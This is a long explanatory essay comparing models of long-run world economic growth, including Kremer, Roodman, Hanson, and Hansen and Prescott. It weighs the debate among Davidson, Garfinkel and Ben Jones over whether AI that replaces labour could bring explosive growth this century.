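| Outcome by 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Explosive growth: above 30% a year for more than ten years | about 30% |
| Large increase: above 5% a year for more than twenty years, but no explosion | about 8% |
| Growth continues at between 1.5% and 5% | about 25% |
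| Growth falls below 1.5% | about 40% |

The figures add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding. Davidson says they are rough, and that on another day he might have put the first figure as low as 15% or as high as 60%. He is more confident in his main claim, that the probability of explosive growth is above 10%. A slowdown is the most likely single outcome in the table.

Very little of the 30% comes from the argument in this section. Davidson gave about a 45% chance that AI able to do any remote job as well as a top human worker would arrive in time to matter by 2100, and about a 60% chance that such AI would lead to explosive growth. Multiplying these gives 27%. For the remaining 55% of futures, in which such AI doesn't arrive in time, Davidson allowed a 2% chance that growth explodes anyway, through some other technology or an unforeseen cause, which adds about one percentage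 point.

The 45% relies on forecasts made in or before 2021, and anyone who now thinks such AI is much more likely will get a higher total. If the 45% were raised to 90% and the other numbers stayed the same, the total would be 54%, and the share from unknown causes would shrink to 0.2 points. Davidson thought that 5% or 10% could be reasonable in place of the 2%, and someone who trusts no theory of growth might choose an even higher number. The 2% is low because Davidson has a theory, in which growth sped up for thousands of years through the ideas feedback loop and stopped speeding up when birth rates fell.

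## Second view: growth had been accelerating for millennia

The second view, which includes Davidson's theory, holds that the economist of 1400 was right to extrapolate but fitted the wrong curve. The growth rate had been rising slowly for thousands of years as the world economy got larger, and a curve that allowed for this would have implied much faster growth later. Growth whose percentage rate rises over time is called super-exponential. If the rate rises with the size of the economy, growth is also hyperbolic, meaning that its formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

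### The ideas feedback loop

The explanation relies on the fact that people can share an idea without using it up. Only one farmer at a time can use a plough, but every farmer in the world can use the same method of ploughing. A larger population has more people who might discover something useful, and each discovery can benefit all of them. In a Malthusian economy, the extra output then supports more people, who make further discoveries, in a cycle called the ideas feedback loop.

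Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned the loop into two equations. The first says that people invent things at a fixed rate per head, so that

growth rate of technology = c × L

where L is the number of people and c measures how inventive each of them is. The second is the Malthusian rule that better technology ends up as more people. How many more depends on α, the importance of land in production. Kremer's α is about one third, so a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. Putting the two together gives

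growth rate of population = (c / α) × L

A world with twice as many people therefore grows at twice the percentage rate. By contrast, a bacterial colony with plenty of food doubles in the same time whether it is large or small.

Kremer compared this prediction with population estimates from a million years ago to 1990. Each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more population growth a year. For 1400, when the estimated population was 350 million, the fitted line implies growth of 0.18% a year, and the estimated rate over the following century was 0.19%. The overall fit is less impressive than that match suggests, because the fast growth of the last two centuries strongly influences it. When Kremer gave long periods more weight than short ones, the share of the variation that the line explains fell from 92% to 62%, although its slope hardly changed. Without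 that weighting, the relationship also disappears for long stretches, such as the centuries after Rome began to decline.

Kremer rejected the idea that technology speeds up by building on itself, regardless of population, because its implications for the twentieth century were wrong. To explain the earlier acceleration on its own, this effect would have to make technology grow eight times as fast with each doubling. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, but its growth did not speed up by anything like that much.

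A stronger objection is that research gets harder as technology advances. This weakens the loop but doesn't necessarily break it. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, the population growth rate in Kremer's model still rises with population, but only in proportion to population to the two-thirds power. In an illustrative model of Roodman's, where output can increase machines, skills, population and technology, the acceleration would stop only if each doubling of technology cut the yield of a given investment in research more than 500-fold. An estimate from American data for 1930 to 2015 implies a cut of about eightfold.

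A simple example that Roodman wrote for Open Philanthropy shows why the loop is so strong when every input can grow. An economy starts with one unit of technology and one unit of each other input, and produces one unit of output. Investment then doubles every input. Doubling the workers and machines doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output is four. With four times as much to invest, the economy triples every input in the next generation, and output rises ninefold to 36. By the same rule, output rises 49-fold in the generation after that.

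### Kremer's five regions

It is hard to separate the effect of population from the effects of other changes over the same millennia using world population figures alone. Kremer therefore looked for regions that had developed without contact with each other. When the ice sheets melted, from around 10,000 BC, rising seas nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small nearby Flinders Island. If these regions began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more potential inventors and should have advanced faster.

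By 1500 the five regions ranked in the same order by technology as by size. The Old World was ahead, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australia, home to hunter-gatherers, came third. The Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island had died out about four thousand years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculated that if technology had nothing to do with initial population, the chance of this exact order would be 1 in 120.

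Kremer also chose a rate of invention that reproduced the Old World's population density, then used the model to calculate how densely populated each region should have been.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Kremer's calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched by design) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
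| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The calculation roughly matches the actual population density of Australia and probably Tasmania, but it gives the Americas less than a sixth of their actual density. It also requires people to have been about six times as inventive as the world population figures imply. At that rate of invention, the Old World's population should have been growing about 1.4% a year in 1500 and would have become infinite some 73 years later. The world's population actually grew about 0.25% a year in the sixteenth century. Kremer suggested that errors in the early population figures and differences in land might explain part of the discrepancy, and called some of the assumptions heroic.

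The ranking is better evidence than the densities, but it covers only five regions. The figure of 1 in 120 makes it unlikely that the order is a coincidence, but it doesn't show that population was the cause, because large regions also differ from small ones in other ways. Davidson notes that Eurasia seems to have had a better supply of plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, which could by itself have brought farming to Eurasia sooner. Isolation matters too. Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, the article Kremer used for the account of Tasmania, treats the island as an extreme case of what happens to a society with no neighbours to learn from.

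Research on smaller societies gives the idea some further support. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* found that islands with few people had simpler technology around the time of early European contact. Two earlier systematic tests had found no such effect, but they used continental peoples and lacked data on each group's contact with others. Very small, isolated populations probably struggle to maintain and improve their technology, but this does not show that invention rises in proportion to population in a world of hundreds of millions.

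### When the curve reaches infinity

Kremer's rule is a special case of a more general formula. Write Y for world output and suppose that its growth rate is

g = aY^B

where a and B are constants. If B is zero, output grows exponentially at the rate a. If B is one, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles. At one half, it rises by about 41%.

The growth rate is the yearly change in output divided by output, so

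dY/dt = aY^(1+B)

Dividing both sides by Y^(1+B) and integrating from today, when output is Y₀, gives

Y^(−B) = Y₀^(−B) − aBt

The right-hand side shrinks steadily as time passes. When it reaches zero, Y must be infinite. That happens after

t = 1 / (B × aY₀^B) = 1 / (B × g₀)

years, where g₀ is today's growth rate. Anyone who knows B therefore needs only the current growth rate to work out the date.

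Roodman's estimate of B for world output since 10,000 BC is 0.55. At that value, output would become infinite in about 6,060 years if growth is now 0.03% a year, in 606 years if it is 0.3%, and in 61 years if it is 3%. Each tenfold rise in the growth rate takes a tenth as long as the one before. Davidson uses this pattern to answer people who think a jump to 30% growth within a century is too fast. On this curve, growth rises from 3% to 30% in 55 years.

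No economy can produce an infinite amount of anything. The infinity appears because the formula treats growth as continuous, so each gain in output immediately speeds up the next. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) notes that its model of hyperbolic growth never reaches infinity when time moves in steps. In real economies, new methods take time to spread, which also prevents output from becoming infinite. The date is therefore best read as the time by which the formula must have failed, though growth could become extremely fast before then.

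Suppose the economist of 1400 had known the formula. The table shows the year in which output would become infinite for different measured growth rates and values of B.

| Growth rate measured in 1400 | B = 0.25 | B = 0.55 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5400 | 3218 | 2400 |
| 0.2% | 3400 | 2309 | 1900 |
| 0.3% | 2733 | 2006 | 1733 |
| 0.37% | 2481 | 1891 | 1670 |

With B at 0.55, an economist who measured growth of 0.3% would have predicted infinite output in about 2006, and so very fast growth in the twentieth century. That forecast would have been far better than one of steady 0.1% growth. But an economist who measured growth of 0.1% would have predicted infinite output only after 3200, and would have had almost as little warning of the Industrial Revolution as one who assumed constant growth.

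These two measurements are 0.2 percentage points apart. A 10% mistake in one population figure would produce an error of half that size over a century, which would move the date of 2006 about 300 years later or 150 years earlier. The same error matters much less when growth is fast. At 3% a year, it moves the date by about two years. A modern forecaster who trusts the formula can therefore measure the starting point well enough, but would still need to know B and whether the formula applies at all.

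The rates of 0.3% and above come from the century after 1400, which the economist could not have seen. With Roodman's average of 0.11% a year for the four centuries before 1400, the formula reaches infinity around the year 3050. Growth had also been falling over those centuries, and the formula gives no date for an economy that isn't growing.

AI Impacts tried similar extrapolations using De Long's figures, which imply a B of between 0.5 and 0.75. Data from about the year 0 to 500 implied that output would become infinite between 1700 and 2000, and data from 500 to 1000 implied a date of about 2100. Data from 1300 to 1950 gave a date in the later twentieth century. The figures from late antiquity point strikingly to roughly the right era. But these three periods leave out the years from 1000 to 1300, when output in De Long's series grew slowly and then shrank. The 1300 to 1950 estimate also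 includes the Industrial Revolution, so it is weak evidence of what anyone could have predicted beforehand.

### Roodman's model of an unpredictable history

Plagues and lucky inventions push any real economy off a smooth curve. Roodman built a model that allows for such shocks, with world output as its only variable. The growth rate in the model has three parts: one that rises with output, as in the formula above; a constant, for steady losses or gains; and a random part. A disaster that reduces output also reduces the growth that follows, so a single early setback can delay later growth by centuries.

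Roodman estimated the model from output figures for 10,000 BC to 2019, then simulated alternative histories from the same starting point. Of the twenty shown in the account for Open Philanthropy, one exploded before 3000 BC, while others still hadn't done so by AD 5000. Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 such simulations. That is a good fit but not a very demanding test, because the simulated histories vary so widely that many different records would fall near the middle, and because Roodman had used the same record to estimate the model.

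When the model starts from output in 2019, its median date for output to become infinite is 2047. Davidson used the model to estimate when growth would first exceed 30% a year. The median was 2043, with an 80% chance of a date between 2034 and 2065.

A stricter test is to fit the model only to data up to some date and see how well it predicts the next figure. Using data up to 1700, Roodman found that actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to predict them included the earlier fast growth. If the model were right, three results this high in a row would be unlikely. One of Kremer's earlier tests on population data ending in 1960 hints at the same problem, since it shows a break in 1800. The nineteenth century therefore looks like more than a continuation of an old trend.

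Since then the errors have been in the opposite direction. World output has grown more slowly than the model predicts since 1960, according to Davidson, and Roodman's own results show four low figures in a row since 1990. The simple formula, which reaches infinity in 2047, implies that the world economy should have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019, roughly twice the actual rate.

A further experiment shows why this kind of acceleration would be hard to predict. Roodman simulated an economy with separate stocks of people, technology, machines and skills, then ran the simulation again with 0.3% more of everything except people at the start. In the first run, the economy sank into permanent poverty. In the second, it barely changed for a very long time and then grew explosively around 1800, a date Roodman had chosen the starting values to produce. For most of that time, an economist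 living in the second economy would have had good reason to forecast little change.

### Why growth stopped accelerating

The usual explanation for the slow growth since then is that people began having fewer children. From about 1880, birth rates in the leading economies fell as incomes rose, a change known as the demographic transition. Extra output, which had previously supported a larger population, now went into making people richer and better educated. It therefore no longer led to the population growth that the loop needed to produce more ideas.

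Davidson explains this in terms of accumulable inputs, which are inputs to production that increase when output increases. Before the transition, labour, machines and technology were all accumulable. Doubling all three more than doubles output, which lets growth keep accelerating. Once labour stopped rising with output, only machines and technology were still accumulable. With realistic numbers, the feedback between those two is too weak to overcome the growing difficulty of research, so growth stopped accelerating. It could start accelerating again if AI systems did the work of extra people.

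The timing fits reasonably well. Income per person in the frontier economies stopped accelerating around 1900, soon after birth rates there began to fall. World population growth kept rising until 1968, when it peaked at 2.1% a year, and has since halved. *Models of the World human population growth* (2009) found a similar turning point in the surplus people produce beyond bare subsistence. The growth rate of that surplus rose in line with world population until around 1960, when there were about three billion people, and then began to fall.

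Economists have proposed different reasons for the fall in births. In Oded Galor and David Weil's 2000 model, faster technical progress makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and invest more in each. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) bases its explanation on the value of parents' time. When people are very poor, a higher wage lets them afford more children. As wages keep rising, parents give up more income for each hour they spend on a child, and eventually they choose smaller families.

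Jones's model produces thousands of years of near-stagnation, a sharp rise in income around the Industrial Revolution and then a fall in births, all without an outside shock. It gets the path of income about right but predicts too large a population. To match the population record exactly, Jones let the rewards for invention change over time, as they might when societies introduce patents or protect property better. In this version, people in the twentieth century produced about 110,000 times as many ideas a year as people around 25,000 BC. The larger population multiplied the number of ideas by 108, the greater stock of earlier knowledge by about 4, and better rewards for inventors by 245.

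If those numbers are right, population growth explains only part of the acceleration. Jones found that without the twentieth-century improvement in rewards, the Industrial Revolution would have come more than 300 years later. But nobody has measured these rewards over 25,000 years. Jones calculated what they must have been for the model to fit, so the factor of 245 also includes the effects of everything the model leaves out. It is reasonable to conclude that something besides population mattered a great deal, but we can be less sure that it was property rights.

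The demographic transition makes it hard to take the date of 2043 at face value. Davidson adjusted Roodman's model to start from today's actual growth rate, which moves explosive growth about 40 years later. The simple formula gives a similar date, with growth rising from 3% in 2019 to 30% in about 2074 when B is 0.55. But the adjustment corrects only the starting point. The model still assumes that growth will speed up as output rises, which hasn't happened in the frontier economies for more than a century. Davidson therefore concludes that these models don't by themselves give a reason to expect acceleration this century.

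### Was growth hyperbolic before industry?

The demographic transition can explain the end of a long acceleration in growth, but only if that acceleration happened. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* tested the claim that growth was hyperbolic from the beginning of farming to the twentieth century, meaning that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy. Garfinkel looked at several sets of archaeological data as well as the usual population estimates, and found "very little empirical support" for the claim. The best-grounded data were slightly at odds with it.

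Garfinkel also questioned Kremer's model. With newer data for one of its main parameters, the model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth, depending on how one estimates that parameter. Garfinkel's reading on the history of farming suggested that invention was less important to growth before the Industrial Revolution than the model assumes. Farmers could increase output by clearing more land, keeping more animals or adopting a crop from elsewhere, without inventing anything.

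Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. If the growth rate is proportional to size, B is exactly one, but Roodman's formula reaches infinity at a finite date for any B above zero. Evidence against a B of one is therefore not evidence against a value such as 0.55.

This reply is mathematically correct but less useful for forecasting. With B at 0.1, an economist who measured 0.3% growth in 1400 would have predicted infinite growth more than 3,300 years later. When Garfinkel estimated the exponent from world population figures up to 1700, the plausible range ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range excludes Kremer's value of one, but it includes both zero, which would mean ordinary exponential growth, and positive values, which would eventually produce an explosion. Someone living before the Industrial Revolution could not have told from those figures which kind of growth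 was under way.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended the accelerating curve with a comparison over a longer period. World output grew about fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over the previous ten thousand years. Kremer's figures show only a 42-fold rise in population over that time, and income per person changed little, so growth must have been slower in the earlier period. But the argument depends on the doubtful figure for output in the year 1. If output only doubled between the year 1 and 1500, the same calculation implies a hundredfold rise over the previous ten thousand years, which is fairly close to the estimated rise.

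Christiano also pointed out that growth kept speeding up after 1500, when the figures are better, and that a single accelerating curve explains this with fewer assumptions than several periods of steady growth. Garfinkel answered that the figures for 1500 to 1800 are still poor, and that a change from one kind of economy to another over a few centuries could produce the same acceleration.

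## Third view: growth moves in separate phases

Garfinkel suggested that the figures after 1500 might reflect a change from one kind of economy to another, and the third view extends this explanation to all of history. If it is right, the economist of 1400 could not have done better by choosing a different curve, because the cause of the later growth was not yet affecting output. Economists have supported the view with a model of how a new kind of economy can appear suddenly, and with a statistical fit of several periods of steady growth to the historical record.

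### A better method that does not pay yet

Hansen and Prescott (2002), in *Malthus to Solow*, imagine an economy that makes a single good and has two methods of making it. The Malthus method uses land, labour and capital, such as tools and buildings. The Solow method, which shares its name with Robert Solow's standard model of modern growth, needs no land. In symbols,

Malthus output = M × K^φ × L^μ × X^(1 − φ − μ)

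Solow output = S × K^θ × L^(1 − θ)

where K is capital, L the number of workers and X the fixed amount of land. M and S measure how productive each method is, and the exponents measure how much each input matters. Doubling the workers and the capital doubles output under the Solow method. Under the Malthus method output less than doubles, because the land stays the same.

At the start S is so low that nobody uses the Solow method. M improves, the population grows to match, and living standards stay flat, as in any Malthusian economy. Meanwhile S improves too. Anyone who tried the Solow method would have to pay the going wage w and the going rent on capital r, so the cheapest way to make one unit of the good would cost

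(1/S) × (r/θ)^θ × (w/(1 − θ))^(1 − θ)

Wages and rents hardly change in a Malthusian economy, so this cost falls as S rises. Once it drops below the value of the unit, the method becomes profitable, and workers and capital start moving into it. Living standards then rise because, as Hansen and Prescott explain, population growth has less influence on income per person. The structure of the economy stays the same throughout, and the switch is inevitable as long as productivity keeps improving.

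A simplified example without capital shows how little warning there would be. Suppose a worker on the land always earns 1, and a worker using the Solow method produces an amount that grows by 1% a year and reaches 1 in 1800. That amount is 0.02 in 1400, 0.37 in 1700 and 0.91 in 1790. Nobody uses the method before 1800, because working the land pays better. After 1800 everyone uses it, and income per person, which had been constant, grows by 1% a year. Perfect records of output, wages and population up to 1799 would be identical to those of an economy in which the Solow method never improved, so an economist could have foreseen the change only by studying the method itself while it was still unprofitable.

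The real change was less abrupt than the model's, partly because real economies make many goods. A new method can become profitable for making cotton thread long before it does for bread, and in one country long before another, so world growth rises gradually. The model also assumes, without explaining why, that the Solow method improves even during the centuries when nobody uses it. The date of the switch depends entirely on that assumption. In the example, improvement of 0.8% a year from the same level in 1400 would delay the switch by a century. Hansen and Prescott therefore show that steady causes can produce a sudden change, but they don't explain why the change came when it did.

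### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (2000) worked from the historical record instead. His growth modes are regimes in which output grows exponentially. He used De Long's preferred series of world output for the period since 10,000 BC. For earlier dates, going back two million years, he used population estimates based largely on genetics.

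The simplest version adds several exponentials together:

Y = a₁ × 2^(t/D₁) + a₂ × 2^(t/D₂) + …

Each D is a doubling time, and each a sets its term's starting size. A term with a short doubling time can be too small to notice for thousands of years and then overtake the rest. Hanson chose the values that minimised the squared errors in the logarithm of output, so that a given percentage error counted equally at every date. A good fit required four terms, one of which, with a doubling time of 58 years, had no obvious historical meaning and seemed only to make the Industrial Revolution gradual enough.

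Hanson preferred a second version, which needs only three terms because it lets the speed of each transition vary. It combines an old mode x and a new mode y as

Y = (x^c + y^c)^(1/c)

When c is 1, this is ordinary addition. A higher c makes the switch sharper, and a c close to zero makes it very slow. The estimates of c were 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Hanson suggested that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, while industry and farming helped each other.

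| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest term | Doublings of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 9.2 by 2000 |

The date of 2020 implies that the world economy was still shifting to industry when Hanson wrote, and that growth would keep rising towards 11% or 12% a year. So far, growth has not followed that path. The fitted curve implies that output grew 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but Roodman notes that it only doubled. Hanson's data include De Long's adjustment for new goods, and continuing that adjustment at its twentieth-century pace would raise the actual figure to about 2.3. The four-term version, in which industry doubles every 15 years, comes closer, implying 2.4-fold growth over the same period.

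In both versions, the economist of 1400 had little evidence that faster growth was coming. In the preferred version, the industrial mode raises the growth rate in 1400 from 0.076% a year to 0.095%. In the four-term version, the faster terms raise it from 0.081% to 0.108%. Over a century, an error of 2% or 3% in one population figure would hide either difference.

A small, fast-growing activity might have given more warning than total output. Hanson points out that the number of scientific journals doubled about every 15 years from 1750, at a time when world output took around a century to double. But activities that grow faster than the economy nearly always slow down before they are large enough to change its growth rate.

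### The forecast of a next mode

To predict another mode, Hanson assumed that output would double about as many times before the new mode took over as it had in earlier modes, and that the doubling time would then shorten by a similar factor. For an extra comparison, he treated the evolution of animal brains as a mode before hunting, since the largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years.

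Each new mode in the preferred version had a doubling time roughly 150 to 250 times shorter than the last. Another such step would cut the doubling time from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The four-term version fits the record almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, but gives doubling times for the next mode from about 18 days to four years. At the slow end, output would grow by 19% a year, which is below Davidson's threshold for explosive growth.

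The forecast dates vary as much. The preferred version of the method gives 1976, 1996 or 2072, depending on which earlier mode is used to estimate the length of the present one. Counting doublings slightly differently gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. Hanson concluded that a new mode might well appear within a century, although in the abstract of the paper's final version he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" this.

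Hanson tested the models by fitting them to data up to 1900. The four-term version predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. The preferred version predicted 22-fold growth because it placed the industrial transition forty years too late, though it got the new doubling time almost exactly right. Hanson took this as a sign that such models predict speed better than timing. But the data up to 1900 include the Industrial Revolution, so the test cannot show whether anyone could have predicted that transition beforehand.

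A harder test is to apply the method in 1400, using the table's figures for hunting and farming. If farming had lasted for as many doublings as hunting, it would have given way around the year 3200 to a new mode with a doubling time of four to six years. The forecast is right that a huge increase in growth was possible, but its date is more than a thousand years too late, and its growth rate is several times higher than any the world has yet seen.

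### Roodman's re-examination

Roodman reviewed Hanson's paper while developing the model of smooth but random acceleration, and found the statistical case for separate modes weaker than it looks. Hanson reports an average error of 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, far larger than the error for either set of modes. But Roodman objects, in the discussion below *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, that Hanson never specifies how random shocks affect growth. Without that, nobody can calculate how probable the actual record is under each model.

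The comparison also favours Hanson's versions because they are more flexible. Each has eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola has three. Any rising hyperbola can be written as a sum of infinitely many exponentials, so a sum of just a few well-chosen exponentials would fit the record closely even if growth had accelerated smoothly.

Roodman also points out that the equations, taken literally, imply that the growth processes behind farming and industry were already at work among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, in amounts too small to measure. Traced back that far at a doubling time of 6.3 years, the industrial economy would have been far smaller than a single atom. The modes are more believable as a description of past growth than as an explanation of it.

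Roodman also objects that Hanson's pattern, if it continues indefinitely, implies infinite output at a finite date, just as a hyperbolic curve does. If every mode lasts about eight doublings and the next one doubles output every two weeks, that mode will end after four months. The mode after that would last less than a day, and the one after that a few minutes, so infinitely many modes would fit into little more than four months. Hanson avoids this conclusion only by expecting growth to run into physical limits. A forecaster who rejects smooth acceleration because it predicts infinite output therefore has the same reason to reject Hanson's pattern without those limits.

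Roodman, whose own model had underestimated output in 1820, still finds it quite plausible that growth accelerates in bursts, but gives significant weight to the possibility that all the bursts are in the past. The view also lacks a simple theory that produces one burst after another. Hansen and Prescott explain a single jump, and their model economy has no third production method to move to.

### What two or three transitions can show

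Hanson's forecast relies on two completed modes, hunting and farming, and there is very little evidence for the hunting mode. The only data before 10,000 BC are two population estimates, for two million years ago and about 750,000 BC. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson cites archaeological work against a sudden revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago, which is consistent with a single long hunting mode. But he now expects that the change to farming was gradual, with growth speeding up from about 100,000 years ago, whereas his 2000 fit showed a sharp change.

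It is also unclear what should count as a transition. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year, not a constant percentage, and that this amount stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Percentage growth therefore falls during each phase. If productivity rises each year by 2% of today's level, growth will have fallen to 1% by the time productivity doubles. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reports further evidence that the yearly increase is constant and finds that professional forecasts follow the same pattern.

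Philippon briefly suggests that the breaks come at random, with a chance of about 0.5% to 1% a year, which would give a 31% to 52% chance of at least one by 2100. But the breaks of 1830 and 1930 were far smaller than the jump that Hanson predicts, so the estimate is of little use for forecasting explosive growth. The Roots of Progress finds a constant chance unsatisfying, because growth has accelerated over the long run and the theory should explain why.

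The largest uncertainty is whether to measure the length of a phase in years or in doublings of output. Hanson's *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* counts nine doublings for hunting, seven and a half for farming and a bit over nine so far for industry. Output has since doubled about once more, for a total of about 27. With two transitions in 27 doublings, Sevilla and Erdil's formula for repeated events gives a 19% chance of another in the next three doublings, or about seventy years at present growth. With two transitions in two million years, the formula gives a chance of less than 0.01% in the next seventy years.

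Hanson offers a reason to prefer doublings. A new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, or a larger economy may make more attempts to find one. Under either idea, change depends on scale, as it does in the second view, and neither idea has been tested on more than these few cases. Industry has lasted for more doublings than hunting or farming did. That could mean a new phase is overdue or that phases have no typical length, but we cannot tell from three cases, one of them unfinished.

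### What the view implies for AI

The table compares the forecasts of the second and third views. The smooth-acceleration forecasts use Roodman's exponent of 0.55. The separate-phases forecasts use the growth rate of Hanson's farming mode for 1400 and recent world growth for today.

| | Smooth acceleration | Separate phases |
|---|---|---|
| Growth after 1400 | Rises as output rises | About 0.08% a year until a new phase begins |
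| Output in 2000, with 1400 as 1 (De Long: 230 to 913) | 2 if growth in 1400 was 0.1%, 7 if it was 0.2%, over 4,000 if it was 0.3% | 1.6 if no new phase begins |
| Growth from now on | Passes 30% a year around 2043, or some 40 years later when corrected for today's slower growth | About 3% a year until a new phase begins |
| Main weakness | Growth has not accelerated as predicted since 1960 | Gives no reliable date or speed for a new phase |

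The third view predicts no acceleration until a new phase begins, so it appeals to people who doubt that AI will transform growth. Garfinkel concluded that because the evidence for smooth acceleration is weak, we have less reason to expect a future explosion. That is fair as far as extrapolation goes, because a forecaster can no longer predict an explosion by extending a past trend. But the third view also holds that growth has jumped at least once before, with almost no sign in the earlier figures. Anyone who uses it to rule out another jump needs to explain why growth jumped before and why that cause no longer operates.

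Physical limits could be such a reason, but at present growth rates they are thousands of years away. A better reason, suggested by Hansen and Prescott's model, is that industry escaped the limit set by land, which an economy can do only once. This reason holds only if no other input can become the limit and then be overcome. Labour might be such an input if AI could do most work.

If AI did start a new phase, it would probably begin in a small part of the economy. A participant in the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* imagined an automated sector that doubles every one or two years. When the sector made up 1% of the economy, it would add between 0.4 and 1 percentage point to annual growth, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary good year. Three to seven years later, it would make up 10% of the economy and add about five points.

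## Fourth view: the case of 1400 says little about AI

Many economists accept that growth sped up enormously after 1700, whether smoothly or in a jump, but think we can learn very little about AI from it. The economist Ben Jones, who has written on AI and growth with Charles Jones, argued for this view in a review of Davidson's 2021 report. He praised the report but thought growth of 30% a year was very unlikely.

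### Ten times faster or three points faster

Davidson argued that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% a year to 3%, so another tenfold rise to 30% has some precedent. Ben Jones objected that this ratio depends almost entirely on the starting rate, which nobody knows well and which was close to zero for most of history. The increase in percentage points is much easier to establish, because it is about three whatever the exact starting rate. The table shows the growth rate each measure implies if the same increase happens again.

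| Assumed growth before industry | Rise to 3%, as a ratio | Next rate, by the same ratio | Next rate, by the same number of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 10 | 30% | 5.7% |
| 0.1% | 30 | 90% | 5.9% |
| 0.03% | 100 | 300% | 6.0% |
| 0% | infinite | infinite | 6.0% |

He also pointed out that at 30% annual growth, income per person would grow about 700-fold in 25 years, or a thousandfold with Ben Jones's slightly shorter doubling time. American income per person is now roughly a hundred times the minimum that keeps a person alive, so by his count a single generation would have to make ten times as much progress as humanity has made so far. Firms would need to replace their equipment every few years with something twice as productive. The owners and workers who lost out would try to stop them, and governments already struggle with such conflicts at 2% growth.

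Davidson replied with an imagined conversation between two economists in 1600. One says that growth has already risen from 0.03% to 0.3%, so nobody should dismiss another tenfold rise, to 3%, out of hand. The other answers that the ratio rests on doubtful ancient figures, and that the past shows only that growth can rise by 0.3 points. The second economist adds that 3% growth sounds crazy, because the economy would double in about 25 years and fit centuries of progress into a decade. These are Ben Jones's objections, and the economist who makes them turns out to be wrong.

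The conversation does show that growth can rise by more than its largest past increase. Counting in percentage points, the second economist would have expected growth to reach 0.6% at most. The world grew at about that rate in the eighteenth century, by De Long's lower series, and about five times as fast in the twentieth.

But the first economist was right partly because of a convenient starting point. In Roodman's series, growth averaged 0.11% a year over the four centuries before 1400 and 0.25% in the sixteenth century. Someone comparing those two figures in 1600 would have found that growth had slightly more than doubled, and a second rise of that size would bring it to only about 0.6%. To find a tenfold rise, the economist had to go back to about 5000 BC, when growth first passed 0.03% on Davidson's reading.

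Davidson suggested counting only growth rates that lasted while world output doubled several times, so that the starting rate can't be arbitrarily low. This rule excludes zero but still doesn't single out a ratio of ten. In Hanson's fit, the farming economy grew by about 0.08% a year and lasted for more than seven doublings. The rise from that rate to 3% was about fortyfold, and another fortyfold rise would take growth to roughly 120% a year.

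So Ben Jones is right that the record doesn't particularly support 30%, though it doesn't exclude it either, as Davidson says. Davidson largely accepted the criticism. He said it made him less inclined to rely on the tenfold argument, which he now uses only to answer people who refuse to consider 30% at all.

They came closer to agreeing on how long such growth might last. Ten years at 30% would raise income about 14-fold, which takes nearly ninety years at 3%. Ben Jones found a limited burst like this more plausible than sustained growth at that rate. A century at 30% would multiply income by 250 billion, which he considered as good as infinite.

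Davidson also proposed a way to grow very fast without new inventions or much new infrastructure. World output per person is about $10,000 a year, and some people already consume more than $1 million a year. If AI could bring everyone to that level in 18 years, growth would average about 30% a year. Ben Jones answered that poor countries already fail to use technology that exists elsewhere, largely because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights. He had seen no argument that AI would fix those problems. Davidson thought that a shortage of skills also holds poor countries back, since skilled migrants to them usually earn high salaries, and that AI could supply skills directly. That might help poor countries catch up, but it doesn't explain how the richest countries would grow at 30%.

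### Forecasts of no change that came true

The example of 1400 also exaggerates how badly forecasts of steady growth have done, because people chose it knowing that the forecast would fail. Suppose someone at the start of every century from 1000 to 1900 had forecast that world growth would stay below 0.5% a year for the next hundred years. In all the series compared earlier, the first seven of these ten forecasts would have been correct. The forecast of 1700 would have been slightly too low, and only those of 1800 and 1900 would have failed badly.

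The failure also looks worse because the economist of 1400 never revises the forecast. An economist who forecast one century at a time, always expecting the last century's growth to continue, would have made much smaller mistakes. In De Long's lower series, growth roughly doubled or tripled from each century to the next after 1600. The worst of these forecasts, made in 1900, would have put output in 2000 about six times too low, while the single forecast made in 1400 was wrong by a factor of at least 70.

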